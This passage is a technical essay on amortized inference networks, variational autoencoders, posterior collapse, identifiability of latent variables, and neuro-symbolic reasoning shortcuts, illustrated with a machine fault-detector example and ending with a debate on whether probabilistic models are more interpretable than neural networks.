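MCMC can correct the network's errors but not the model's. Suppose the vibration sensor comes loose and reports −20. Bayes' rule gives a fault probability of about 10⁻³⁰, because −20 is even less likely from a faulty machine than from a sound one. The model is wrong about this reading because neither Gaussian describes a loose sensor, and running MCMC for longer would still give the same answer. If a network returns 0.60 for the same reading, it has approximated the model's posterior badly. Someone who has read the model could predict the 10⁻³⁰ from it, but not the network's 0.60.

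*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, draws the same contrast. A chain that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly, but a network that receives data unlike the simulations it was trained on may return a result that does not follow from the model by any coherent use of Bayes' rule.

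Gloeckler and colleagues found both problems when they compared their networks with MCMC. For the digits, the attack changed the network's estimate but left the true posterior almost unchanged. In the epidemic task, some perturbed curves showed infections rising again after nearly reaching zero, which the simulator cannot produce. There the true posterior also changed substantially, and the network's estimates often seemed arbitrary.

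### Calibration and coverage tests

Running MCMC on every observation would defeat the purpose of amortization, so practitioners usually test a network on simulated data, where they know the true causes. Simulation-based calibration works as follows:

1. Draw a value z* from the prior and simulate an observation x from p(x | z*).
2. Draw 99 values from the network's posterior q(z | x) and count how many are smaller than z*.
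3. Repeat this many times and plot the counts.

If the network returns the exact posterior, z* and the 99 other values come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Posteriors that are too narrow produce too many counts near 0 and 99, because the true value falls outside them too often. Posteriors that are too wide produce too many counts in the middle. The test needs hundreds of posteriors, which a trained network computes almost instantly.

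A coverage test instead measures how often z* falls in the smallest region to which the network assigns a given probability, such as 95%. For a 95% region, the proportion should be 95%.

A useless network can pass both tests. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of one that always returns the prior. For the original fault detector, such a network returns 0.01 after every reading, although the correct values are 0.154 after a high reading and 0.001 after a low one. These errors cancel when averaged over all readings.

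Calibration tests that check one variable at a time can also miss errors in how variables depend on each other. The network with reversed arrows would pass such tests, because it gave the right probabilities for a fault and for hot weather, even though it gave the wrong one for both together. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) describes TARP, a test that checks regions around randomly chosen points in the space of all the parameters, but notes that TARP needs many simulations and may not cover the whole space.

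Passing a coverage test is even less informative about one real observation. In the diffusion example, 0.12% of simulated observations were more extreme than the difficult one. If a network's 95% regions missed the true values for all of those, overall coverage would fall only to 94.9%. With 1,000 test simulations, the standard error of the coverage estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop this small would go unnoticed.

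Local tests focus on simulations that resemble the observation of interest. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists several and notes that they need more computation than global tests. The result can depend on how wide a neighbourhood the tester chooses around the observation. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) reports an epidemic example in which the method passed at one width and failed when the width grew by 10%. Local tests also rely on simulated data, so they cannot show how a network handles data from a loose sensor if the simulator never produces such data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) makes this limitation explicit in its definition of calibration, which assumes that the model under test also generated the data.

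### Overconfidence on the model's own data

Networks can fail coverage tests even when that assumption holds. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural posterior estimation and several other simulation-based methods, some without neural networks, on seven problems, including particle collisions, epidemics and gravitational waves. Every method produced overconfident posteriors in some settings, meaning that their credible regions contained the true value less often than they should.

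Hermans and colleagues consider a posterior that is too narrow worse than one that is too wide. A scientist who excludes a plausible value may pursue the wrong theory, while one who fails to exclude an implausible value has only learned less. They therefore want conservative methods, with coverage at or above the stated level. Common accuracy scores do not distinguish between the two errors, and Hermans and colleagues give an example in which both posteriors receive the same score.

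Their preference suits scientific inference better than control. After two high readings, the posterior is 0.766. If a cautious network returns 0.4 instead, the controller leaves a machine running that it should stop. Gloeckler and colleagues add that posteriors that are always too wide slow learning from data.

In experiments by Hermans and colleagues, averaging the posteriors of several networks raised coverage, but Gloeckler and colleagues found that it gave little protection against attacks. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, trained networks against the worst case among distributions close to the simulated data, which improved coverage when simulations were scarce. Hermans and colleagues stress that good expected coverage does not guarantee that any single posterior is reliable.

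### Training and checking on real observations

Self-consistency losses let a network learn from real observations whose causes are unknown. By Bayes' rule, p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x) equals p(x) for every z. If this ratio varies with z when the network's posterior replaces the exact one, the network's posterior is wrong. In the ELBO example, the ratio differed between fault and no fault because the network returned 0.60 after a high reading. The variance of the log ratio under the network's posterior is 1.07 in that case and zero when the network returns the exact posterior.

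Mishra and colleagues add this variance to the usual loss on simulated pairs. They prove that, with a known likelihood, only the exact posterior minimizes the combined loss, wherever the real observations come from. In their ten-dimensional example, they added 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. The network then recovered the posterior almost perfectly, even for observations several standard deviations from all its training data.

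The method requires a network whose density is easy to compute. The guarantee also fails if a second network has to learn the likelihood, because both networks can be wrong and still be consistent with each other. For example, a posterior network that always returns the prior and a likelihood network that returns a constant satisfy the condition exactly. The loss still improved robustness in this setting when combined with ordinary training on simulations. But self-consistency does not correct the model, so applying it to the loose sensor would train the network to return 10⁻³⁰.

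Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled real data. Many inference networks first compress an observation into a few summary numbers. Domain adaptation trains this step so that summaries of real data are distributed like summaries of simulated data, so the rest of the network receives familiar inputs. Kühmichel and colleagues list it among the methods that can improve robustness. However, it can also hide real differences between the data and the simulations. At a plant where one machine in 13 is faulty, 11.5% of readings are high, compared with 5.9% in the simulations. Matching the summaries would make some high readings look like low ones and hide the extra faults.

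Data augmentation adds corrupted observations to the simulations. In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) studied a model of quick decisions that includes a delay for perception and movement. The delay must be shorter than the fastest response, so a single accidental key press can distort the estimates. On clean simulated data, their standard network was about as accurate as MCMC. For the speed at which people gather evidence, the network's typical error was 0.113, compared with 0.115 for MCMC.

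Wu and colleagues then trained networks on data contaminated with values from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. This training limited how far an outlier could shift the estimates and let the networks tolerate a much larger share of bad data, but it also made their estimates less accurate. Such a network approximates the posterior of a different model, in which some observations are contaminated. Unless the programmer writes the contamination into the model, a reader of the model will be wrong about which posterior the network approximates.

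In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) keep the trained network fixed and adjust the summary of each new observation so that the data predicted from it lie close to the observed data. They report large gains in robustness for little extra computation.

BayesFlow 2 includes checks that measure how far the summary of a real observation lies from the summaries of simulated ones. If the observation is an outlier, the user can try to correct the posterior with importance weights or adapt the network to that observation. Low sampling efficiency from the weights is a further warning. The distance is only a proxy for error, because the summaries also come from a network, which can map a strange observation to an ordinary summary.

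## How training an encoder and a generative model together changes the model

So far the generative model has stayed fixed while a network learned to invert it. A variational autoencoder learns both at once. Rearranging the earlier formula for the log evidence gives

ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) ).

With a fixed model, training can raise the ELBO only by improving the encoder. If the model's parameters can change too, training can also raise it by making the observations more probable under the model, or by moving the model's posterior towards the distribution the encoder already returns.

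Suppose training can adjust the model's probabilities but has data only on readings, not on whether a machine was faulty. For the network that returns a fault probability of 0.60 after a high reading, the adjusted model below closes the gap of 0.517 nats without any change to the network.

| | Original model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a fault | 0.01 | 0.036 |
| High reading if faulty | 0.9 | 0.972 |
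| High reading if sound | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| High reading overall | 0.0585 | 0.0585 |
| Fault after a high reading | 0.154 | 0.60 |

Both models fit the readings equally well because they give a high reading the same overall probability. The controller now stops the machine after one high reading, and anyone who reads the adjusted model will predict this. The behaviour follows from the model again, but only because the model now puts the fault rate at 3.6 times its true value.

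### A bias towards easy posteriors

That adjustment left the fit unchanged, but training will also worsen the fit if doing so reduces the KL divergence by more than it reduces the log evidence. Turner and Sahani (2011) describe the resulting bias in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. The gap between the bound and the log evidence depends on the model's parameters, so the parameters that maximize the bound generally differ from those that fit the data best. The bias is towards parameters for which the approximate posterior is accurate.

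For example, let a vibration reading be x = a(z₁ + z₂) + noise, where z₁ is the shaft's imbalance and z₂ its misalignment. Both have standard Gaussian priors, and the noise has variance 1. The true value of a is 2, so the readings have variance 2a² + 1 = 9. Given a reading, the two causes are negatively correlated, because more imbalance leaves less for misalignment to explain. Most encoders treat the latent variables as independent given x. The best Gaussian encoder of this kind leaves a divergence of

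KL = ½ log [ (1 + a²)² / (1 + 2a²) ],

which grows with a.

| a | Variance of readings under the model | Average log evidence | KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true value) | 9 | −2.518 | 0.511 | −3.028 |
| 1.47 (highest ELBO) | 5.3 | −2.599 | 0.316 | −2.915 |

Training settles on 1.47 however much data it has.

If each cause has its own gain instead of the shared a, training can avoid the loss of fit. Gains of 2.83 and 0 also give a variance of 9, and they make the causes independent given the reading, so the KL divergence is zero. No other model can have a higher ELBO. But a reader of this model would conclude that misalignment doesn't affect vibration, when in the real machine it matters as much as imbalance.

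Unlike imbalance and misalignment, the bias can be useful. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) shows that joint training with a large enough encoder amounts to scoring each decoder by the ELBO it reaches with its best factorized Gaussian encoder. This favours decoders in which each latent variable has a separate effect on the output, which helps if the real causes also have separate effects.

### Posterior collapse

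A latent variable whose gain is 0 has undergone posterior collapse. Its posterior equals its prior for every observation, so it carries no information about the observations. The original fault detector also collapses if the model assigns probability 0.0585 to a high reading whether or not the machine is faulty. A network that always returns the prior then gives the exact posterior, and the ELBO equals the log evidence. The graph still has an arrow from the fault to the reading, but the fault no longer affects the probability of a high reading.

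Collapse is most severe when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without latent variables. Decoders for text are often autoregressive, which means that they predict each word from the words before it. Another way to write the ELBO shows why this matters:

ELBO = E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The ELBO penalizes information in z through the divergence from the prior, so encoding information in z raises the ELBO only if it improves the decoder's predictions by more than the penalty. A decoder that can represent the whole data distribution by itself can reach the highest possible ELBO without using z.

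Scores for fit may not reveal collapsed latent variables. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) trained a variational autoencoder on small colour photographs with a decoder that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones. Of its 512 latent variables, 378 collapsed. A modified training method kept all 512 active, yet the score improved only from 3.518 to 3.494 bits per dimension. When the decoders had to generate whole images from z without seeing the true preceding pixels, only the modified model's images kept details of the input.

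Collapse also affects recent language systems. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that some latent dimensions collapsed to the prior in an autoencoder that compresses text into vectors.

### Is the encoder to blame?

One explanation for posterior collapse is that the encoder learns too slowly. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder with a single latent variable on artificial sequences of ten symbols. For 500 sequences, they tracked the mean of the model's true posterior, computed numerically, and the encoder's estimate of it. Both started near zero, the prior mean. The true posterior means then spread out, so the model had begun to use the latent variable, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. The gap between the two pulled the model's posterior back to the prior,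 where training got stuck.

As a remedy, He and colleagues update the encoder repeatedly, typically 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. They return to ordinary training once the information that z carries about x stops growing, usually within five passes through the data. The model and the ELBO stay the same. The table shows averages over five runs on two sets of online text and one of handwritten characters. Loss is the estimated negative log evidence in nats.

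| Data | Loss, decoder without z | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, extra encoder updates | Active latents out of 32, ordinary → extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 328.0 | 329.0 | 328.2 | 0 → 8.0 |
| Yelp | 358.1 | 358.3 | 356.9 | 0 → 7.4 |
| Characters | 89.73 | 89.41 | 89.05 | 3.0 → 5.6 |

The extra updates prevented complete collapse on both text sets, but training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long. Fit improved only slightly, and on Yahoo the model with active latents did no better than a decoder without latents. Gradually increasing the weight of the KL penalty, a common remedy, did not alone prevent collapse on either text set. Combined with the extra updates, it lowered the loss to 326.7 on Yahoo and 355.9 on Yelp.

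A competing explanation is that the model or its likelihood causes posterior collapse. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, study linear variational autoencoders, which correspond to a probabilistic form of principal component analysis. In these models, the log evidence itself can have local maxima at which latent variables collapse, and the ELBO adds no spurious local maxima. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) also attributes collapse to the model, since it can occur in a linear factor model whose posterior is easy to compute exactly.

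*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for decoders that add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. The collapsed solution becomes stable when the noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. For the vibration readings, the threshold is 9. If an engineer fixes the noise variance at 10, the noise alone produces more variation than the data contain, so the best-fitting gains are zero and no encoder can prevent collapse. In tests on shrunken greyscale photographs, Li and colleagues predicted a threshold of 23.78, and the divergence from the prior fell to zero near that value.

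These findings are compatible. Too much decoder noise causes collapse even with perfect inference, but the threshold does not apply to the autoregressive text decoders that He and colleagues used. Their remedy changed neither the model nor the objective, so the encoder's slow learning must have contributed to collapse in those experiments.

### Remedies and how to check them

Many remedies for posterior collapse force the latent variables to carry information. The "free bits" method, for example, sets a minimum divergence from the prior for each latent dimension. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects this approach for a network that predicts one part of an input from another. Such a network can already use the visible part, so forcing more information into the latent variables than is useful adds noise. The paper instead uses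 a learned prior that depends on the visible part. Training can then reduce the divergence by moving the prior towards the posteriors, so the posteriors need not collapse.

Demisse's method replaces σ with σ^λ, where λ is at least 1, when sampling z = μ + σε from the encoder, but still computes the penalty from σ. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the decoder receives noise with a standard deviation of only 0.25. The objective is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence. The strongest settings also produced worse images when z was drawn from the prior.

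Other proposals restrict the solutions that training can reach. *Spherical VAE with Cluster-Aware Feasible Regions* (2026) maps the data onto a spherical shell and proves that its constraints exclude the collapsed solution. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) moves the dependence between successive words from the decoder into the latent variables, so the decoder can't predict a word from the words before it. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines collapse for individual data points and adds a loss that works with any architecture.

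None of these guarantees that the latent variables mean what their labels suggest, and even checking that the decoder uses them takes care. As evidence that it does, *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) cites a divergence from the prior that stayed above zero throughout training. This is weak evidence, because a fault detector's encoder that returns 0.9 after every reading is 3.8 nats from the prior but carries no information. He and colleagues observed a similar pattern early in training, when the divergence rose but the information in z stayed low. The motion model's other test is more convincing, because changing z partway through a sequence changed the phase of the predicted movement.

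### Why a tighter bound can harm the encoder

If the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence biases the model, a tighter bound should help. The importance-weighted autoencoder obtains one by drawing K values of z from the encoder and averaging their importance weights before taking the logarithm:

ELBO_K = E[ log ( (1/K) Σ p(z_k, x) / q(z_k | x) ) ].

With K = 1, this bound is the ordinary ELBO. For the network that returns 0.60, the gap is 0.517 nats with one sample, 0.288 with two and about 0.007 with 64. The bound becomes almost exact even though the network's error is unchanged.

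*Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) shows that as the number of samples K grows, the bound depends less on the encoder, so the encoder's average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The random error in that gradient shrinks only as 1/√K. Its signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, and going from one sample to 64 cuts it by a factor of about eight. The generative model's gradient does not vanish, so its signal-to-noise ratio eventually grows as √K.

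A larger K also has an advantage for the encoder, because the average gradient then points towards a better proposal for estimating the evidence. In a Gaussian test problem, however, the noise outweighed this advantage. Rainforth and colleagues then trained models of handwritten digits, each with 64 samples per image. The gap in the table is the estimated log evidence minus the 64-sample bound.

| Training objective | Estimated log evidence | Gap |
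|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ELBO, averaged over 64 samples | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| One 64-sample bound | −84.52 | 1.59 |
| 64-sample bound for the model, four 16-sample bounds for the encoder | −84.40 | 1.27 |

The tighter bound produced a better model, but the encoder matched that model less closely. Rainforth and colleagues caution that the gap may be small under the ordinary ELBO because it produces a simpler model whose posterior is easier to learn, the bias that Turner and Sahani describe. Using separate objectives for the encoder and the model kept the better fit and narrowed the gap somewhat, but sampling efficiency remained low.

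### Reading a jointly trained model

A jointly trained generative model partly reflects what its inference network could represent and learn. A good fit supports the model's predictions about observations, but *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out that fit alone does not determine the latent structure. Readers should be especially cautious about a missing effect or independence between causes, since an encoder that can represent only some posterior shapes favours both. In the vibration model with two gains, an encoder that could represent correlated causes would remove the preference for a gain of 0, because any two gains whose squares sum to 8 would then give the same ELBO. Retraining with a more flexible encoder can therefore reveal features that came from the old one.

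Comparing the encoder with the model's exact posterior cannot reveal these errors in the model. In the adjusted fault detector, MCMC would also return 0.60 after a high reading, and the network would pass calibration tests on machines simulated from that model. To discover the error, an engineer would have to inspect real machines with high readings, about 15% of which would be faulty.

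## Readable graphs whose conditional distributions are neural networks

The adjusted fault detector is easy to check against real machines because it has only three numbers, each with a plain meaning. Larger models often have no such numbers. If a sensor's reading depends on every part of the machine with thirty components, its table of conditional probabilities would have more than a billion rows, so a modeller would use a neural network instead. The graph still has its thirty arrows, but an engineer who wants to check one row of the table would find thousands of weights, none of them specific to that row.

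### What the graph still guarantees

Deep Markov models apply this idea to sequences. Let five numbers, z_t, describe a machine's condition in hour t, let x_t be its vibration reading, and let u_t be the load that the operator sets. The model is

p(z, x | u) = p(z_1) p(x_1 | z_1) ∏ p(z_t | z_{t−1}, u_{t−1}) p(x_t | z_t),

where the product runs over hours 2 to T. One network takes the previous hour's condition and load and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each of the five numbers. Another takes the current condition and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the reading.

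Some facts follow from this formula whatever the weights are. Given the machine's present condition, earlier readings don't help predict later ones. The load affects readings only through the machine's condition, so a change of load at noon cannot alter the noon reading. Disconnecting the sensor does not affect the machine, because no arrow leaves the reading.

The claims about changing the load and disconnecting the sensor also require the arrows to run from causes to effects, which an ordinary graphical model does not assume. A reversed graph, with an arrow from the reading to the fault, can represent the original fault detector's joint distribution equally well, but it wrongly implies that tampering with the sensor would cause faults.

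A reader cannot tell from the formula whether a heavier load speeds up wear or slows it down, or whether the effect starts only above some threshold. The load may even have no effect, since an arrow allows a dependence but does not guarantee one, as posterior collapse shows. The independence assumptions are also weaker than they look, because five real numbers can store a great deal about the past. Assuming that only the present condition matters therefore rules out few patterns in the readings.

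In a structured variational autoencoder, the latent variables form a conventional graph with simple distributions, and the model uses a neural network, the decoder, only to link these variables to the observations. For instance, the latent state could be "fault" or "no fault", with a table of hourly probabilities: a working machine develops a fault with probability 0.001, and a faulty one stays faulty with probability 0.9. A reader can work out from the table that faults last ten hours on average and are present about 1% of the time. The decoder could generate a whole sound recording from each state. For inference, an encoder converts each recording into a score for each state, and a standard algorithm combines the scores with the table. The table remains readable, but only the decoder determines which sounds go with "fault".

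### Counterfactuals need more than the graph

Deep structural causal models use networks to answer questions about what would have happened under other circumstances. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020), each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term:

x_k = f_k(ε_k; pa_k).

Here pa_k stands for the parents of x_k. The noise terms ε_k are mutually independent, and neural networks represent the functions f_k, called mechanisms. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the noise from what actually happened, changing a mechanism, and recomputing the outcome with the same noise.

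Suppose a vibration reading is 3f + 2w + ε, where f is 1 for a faulty machine, w is 1 on a hot day and ε is standard Gaussian noise. If a faulty machine read 4.2 on a hot day, the noise must have been 4.2 − 5 = −0.8. With the same noise, the machine would have read 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 on a cool day.

Suppose a network has instead learned a mechanism that reverses the sign of the noise on hot days. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so every reading has the same probability as before, given the fault and the weather. But the reading of 4.2 now implies noise of +0.8, and the answer for a cool day becomes 3.8. The two models have the same graph and fit any data set equally well. Experiments that heat or cool machines could not distinguish them either, because each machine gives its reading in only one kind of weather at a time. An engineer can exclude the reversed mechanism by assuming that the reading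 always rises with the noise, but the graph does not show this assumption.

*Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews the assumptions and guarantees behind such models, concentrating on counterfactual questions that must be answered from observational data and a known causal graph. As the weather example shows, knowing the whole graph is not always enough to determine the answer.

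### Rotating the latent variables

In the weather example, the engineer at least knows what f and w refer to, because someone recorded the faults and the temperature. Nobody records latent variables, so an engineer can't identify what they refer to in the same way.

Suppose a machine has two sensors. Sensor A reads 2z₁ plus noise and sensor B reads z₂ plus noise, where z₁ is the shaft's imbalance and z₂ its misalignment. Both causes have standard Gaussian priors, the noise has variance 1, and readings are deviations from normal. Now define new latent variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

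z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2.

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that turns the axes back before computing the readings gives exactly the same distribution of data:

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of sensor A | 2z₁ | 1.41z₁′ − 1.41z₂′ |
| Mean of sensor B | z₂ | 0.71z₁′ + 0.71z₂′ |
| Variance of A | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of B | 2 | 2 |
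| Covariance of A and B | 0 | 0 |

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If z has the distribution N(0, I), so does Rz for any orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation or reflection. Replacing the decoder g(z) with g(Rᵀz) cancels the change, so the observations keep their distribution. A neural decoder can include Rᵀ in its first layer of weights.

If training arrives at the rotated model and an engineer labels its first latent variable "imbalance", the label is wrong, and the error affects decisions. For a machine with an imbalance of 1 and no misalignment, rebalancing the shaft would bring sensor A from 2 to 0 and leave B at 0. In the rotated model, setting the variable labelled "imbalance" to zero brings A only to 1 and shifts B to −0.5. No amount of data from the two sensors would reveal that this prediction is wrong.

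The usual encoder is biased towards latent variables that are independent given the data, which gives the original model an advantage of 0.10 nats in the ELBO over the other model during training. This advantage would be zero for every rotation if sensor B responded to misalignment as strongly as sensor A responds to imbalance.

### Twelve thousand attempts at disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables responds to only one of the factors that generated the data. Many researchers hoped that variants of the variational autoencoder would find such representations without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can do this for arbitrary generative models.

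Their theorem covers any prior, Gaussian or not, with a density under which two or more latent variables are independent. For every such prior, infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the distribution of the latent variables while making each new variable depend on all the old ones. With uniform variables, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A method that uses only the observations cannot distinguish the original model from the transformed one, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

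The theorem leaves open whether methods succeed in practice, since real data might have a structure that favours the right answer. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, which would take a single graphics processor about two and a half years. They used six methods, each with six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds, on seven sets of images. They knew the factors behind each image, such as an object's shape, position or colour, but hid them from the models. They made some of the sets harder by adding noise or replacing the background with patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

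Locatello and colleagues scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. The random seed and the regularization strength affected the scores more than the choice of method did. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to identify them without the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data sets. They also did not find that disentangled representations let later systems learn from fewer examples.

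The methods made latent values sampled from the encoder uncorrelated, as their training objectives directly encouraged. But users normally take the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods stronger regularization made the means more correlated.

An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. The theorem applies to models of any size, but the experiments used small convolutional networks with ten latent variables, so they do not show how often larger modern models find the right factors.

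### Conditions that identify latent variables

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations determines its latent variables, usually up to their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues recall the classical result that latent variables can be recovered under a linear decoder if they are independent and non-Gaussian. With a nonlinear decoder, this is generally impossible without further information or assumptions. The two-sensor machine shows how three such additions work.

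**Auxiliary variables.** Suppose the plant records whether each machine runs under light or heavy load, and heavy load raises the variance of imbalance from 1 to 4 without affecting misalignment. Sensor A's variance then rises from 5 to 17, while sensor B's stays at 2. The rotated model can reproduce this only if its two latent variables have a covariance of −1.5 under heavy load, so requiring them to be independent under each load excludes the rotation. The load must affect the two causes differently. If it also raised the variance of misalignment to 4, every rotation would fit again. Comparable results for nonlinear decoders need stronger conditions, typically including more than two distinct loads.

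If an engineer bolts a small weight to the shaft and raises its imbalance by 1, sensor A's average rises by 2 and sensor B's does not change. In the rotated model, this intervention raises the first latent variable by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. A modeller can rule out the rotated model by requiring each intervention to change only one latent variable. But if the weight also bends the shaft, the same requirement produces a variable that mixes imbalance with misalignment.

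The sparsest model, meaning the one with the fewest connections, is the original. It has two non-zero gains (the numbers that multiply the latent variables), and its 45-degree rotation has four. Choosing the sparsest model is correct here because each cause affects only one sensor. If both causes affected both sensors, the true model would have four non-zero gains, and some rotation of it would always have three or fewer, so choosing the sparsest model would give a wrong one.

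Even when these conditions identify the variables, someone still has to discover that one represents imbalance and the other misalignment, for instance by measuring a few shafts directly. If those measurements cover enough machines, they can also determine the rotation, even if none of the three conditions holds.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A wrong label might cause trouble if the system feeds the variable into a fixed program that relies on its meaning. In neuro-symbolic predictors, for example, a neural network converts an image or text into concepts such as "pedestrian", and a logical or probabilistic program written by people derives an answer from them. Training usually checks only the answer.

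In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) argue that predictors can reach high accuracy with learned concepts that don't have the intended meaning. They trace these "reasoning shortcuts" to the training loss, which can be at its minimum even when the concepts are wrong. They therefore dispute what they describe as a common belief, that people can understand learned concepts better because the concepts have to comply with the program.

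In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians still stops the car exactly when it should. More data would not help, because this network and a correct one both score perfectly even on a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians.

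Under this rule, the car proceeds only when the scene contains neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so the network must recognize that case correctly. It can report each of the other three cases (a pedestrian, a red light or both) as any of the three, and the car still stops. That makes 27 ways of assigning concepts, of which one is right and 26 are shortcuts.

Other programs constrain the concepts more tightly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a standard task in which a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. The training labels give only the sum. If the training set contains only pairs of 2 and 3 and pairs of 3 and 4, a network that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 3 still gets both sums right. Given a 2 and a 4, however, it returns 4 instead of 6. Adding pairs of 3s to the training set removes this shortcut, because their sum of 6 forces the network to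 read 3 correctly, and the other two digits follow. More varied data can therefore remove a shortcut in the addition task, but not in the driving rule, where the program treats the two concepts identically.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) warns that even when a shortcut never affects the original task, the wrong concepts behind it can compromise generalization to other tasks. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call might reuse the car's network with a program that lets it ignore red lights but not pedestrians. If the network mistakes each for the other, the ambulance stops at a red light when the crossing is empty and drives on when a pedestrian steps out under a green light.

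Training on both rules at once would expose this error. The ambulance's rule requires the network to recognize pedestrians correctly, and together the two rules reduce the 27 assignments to four. The only remaining doubt is whether the network detects a red light when a pedestrian is also present, which a few labelled images could settle. *Right for the Right Reasons* instead uses prototypes, representative examples of each concept that the network compares with new inputs.

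The driving system has a readable structure, and its behaviour on its original task is predictable because its program is correct and the car stops when it should. But its labels are not faithful, so a passenger who asks why the car stopped gets a wrong answer.

### How much work do the labels do?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks this problem undermines the usual case for probabilistic models. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts from a well-known causal graph in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The graph looks easy to interpret, but its mathematics does not depend on the variable names. The same code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.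 If the names were random strings, the graph would look much less interpretable.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world, as when someone finds that a neuron responds reliably to trees. Doing the same for a causal graph would require removing the labels and working out from the model's behaviour what each node represents, which Wentworth considers essentially the same problem. A node labelled "tree" may even be worse than an unnamed neuron, because the label can make people think they know what the node means.

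The rotated machine and the reasoning shortcuts support this argument when the variables are latent, but the argument is weaker for recorded variables. If "season" comes from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, the labels describe how the data were obtained. The labels can still be wrong, as when the engineer's records counted a hot casing as a fault, but an investigator can check the calendar and the valve without analysing the model.

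In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, accepts its main point but calls the title too strong. He compares the number of unlabelled parameters each approach needs for the same task. If a probabilistic program needs five and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, even though the program is still a thousand times smaller. He expects a probabilistic model with human-level general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections learned from data, unlike the small models people write today.

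A deep Markov model may have as many weights as a single large network, but its graph restricts what each group of weights can do. The network that computes the sensor reading does not take the load as an input, so an engineer studying how the load affects wear can ignore its weights.

Other critics of the post point to inference. If researchers found that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a large graph, they would learn a lot about the network, even if they couldn't name a single node. When a system is built to run such an algorithm on an explicit graph, researchers know this from the start. This advantage depends on the algorithm. Without one, a graph of conditional distributions and a neural network are both circuits in which each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. Amortized inference loses much of the advantage, because the inference network can return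 0.60 where the graph implies 0.154.

Another objection is that people already build large models that others can read. Unity, a game engine, contains a configurable model of physical objects. Pixar's RenderMan computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of such a program, but a programmer who sees a wrong shadow in RenderMan can find the code that computes shadows.

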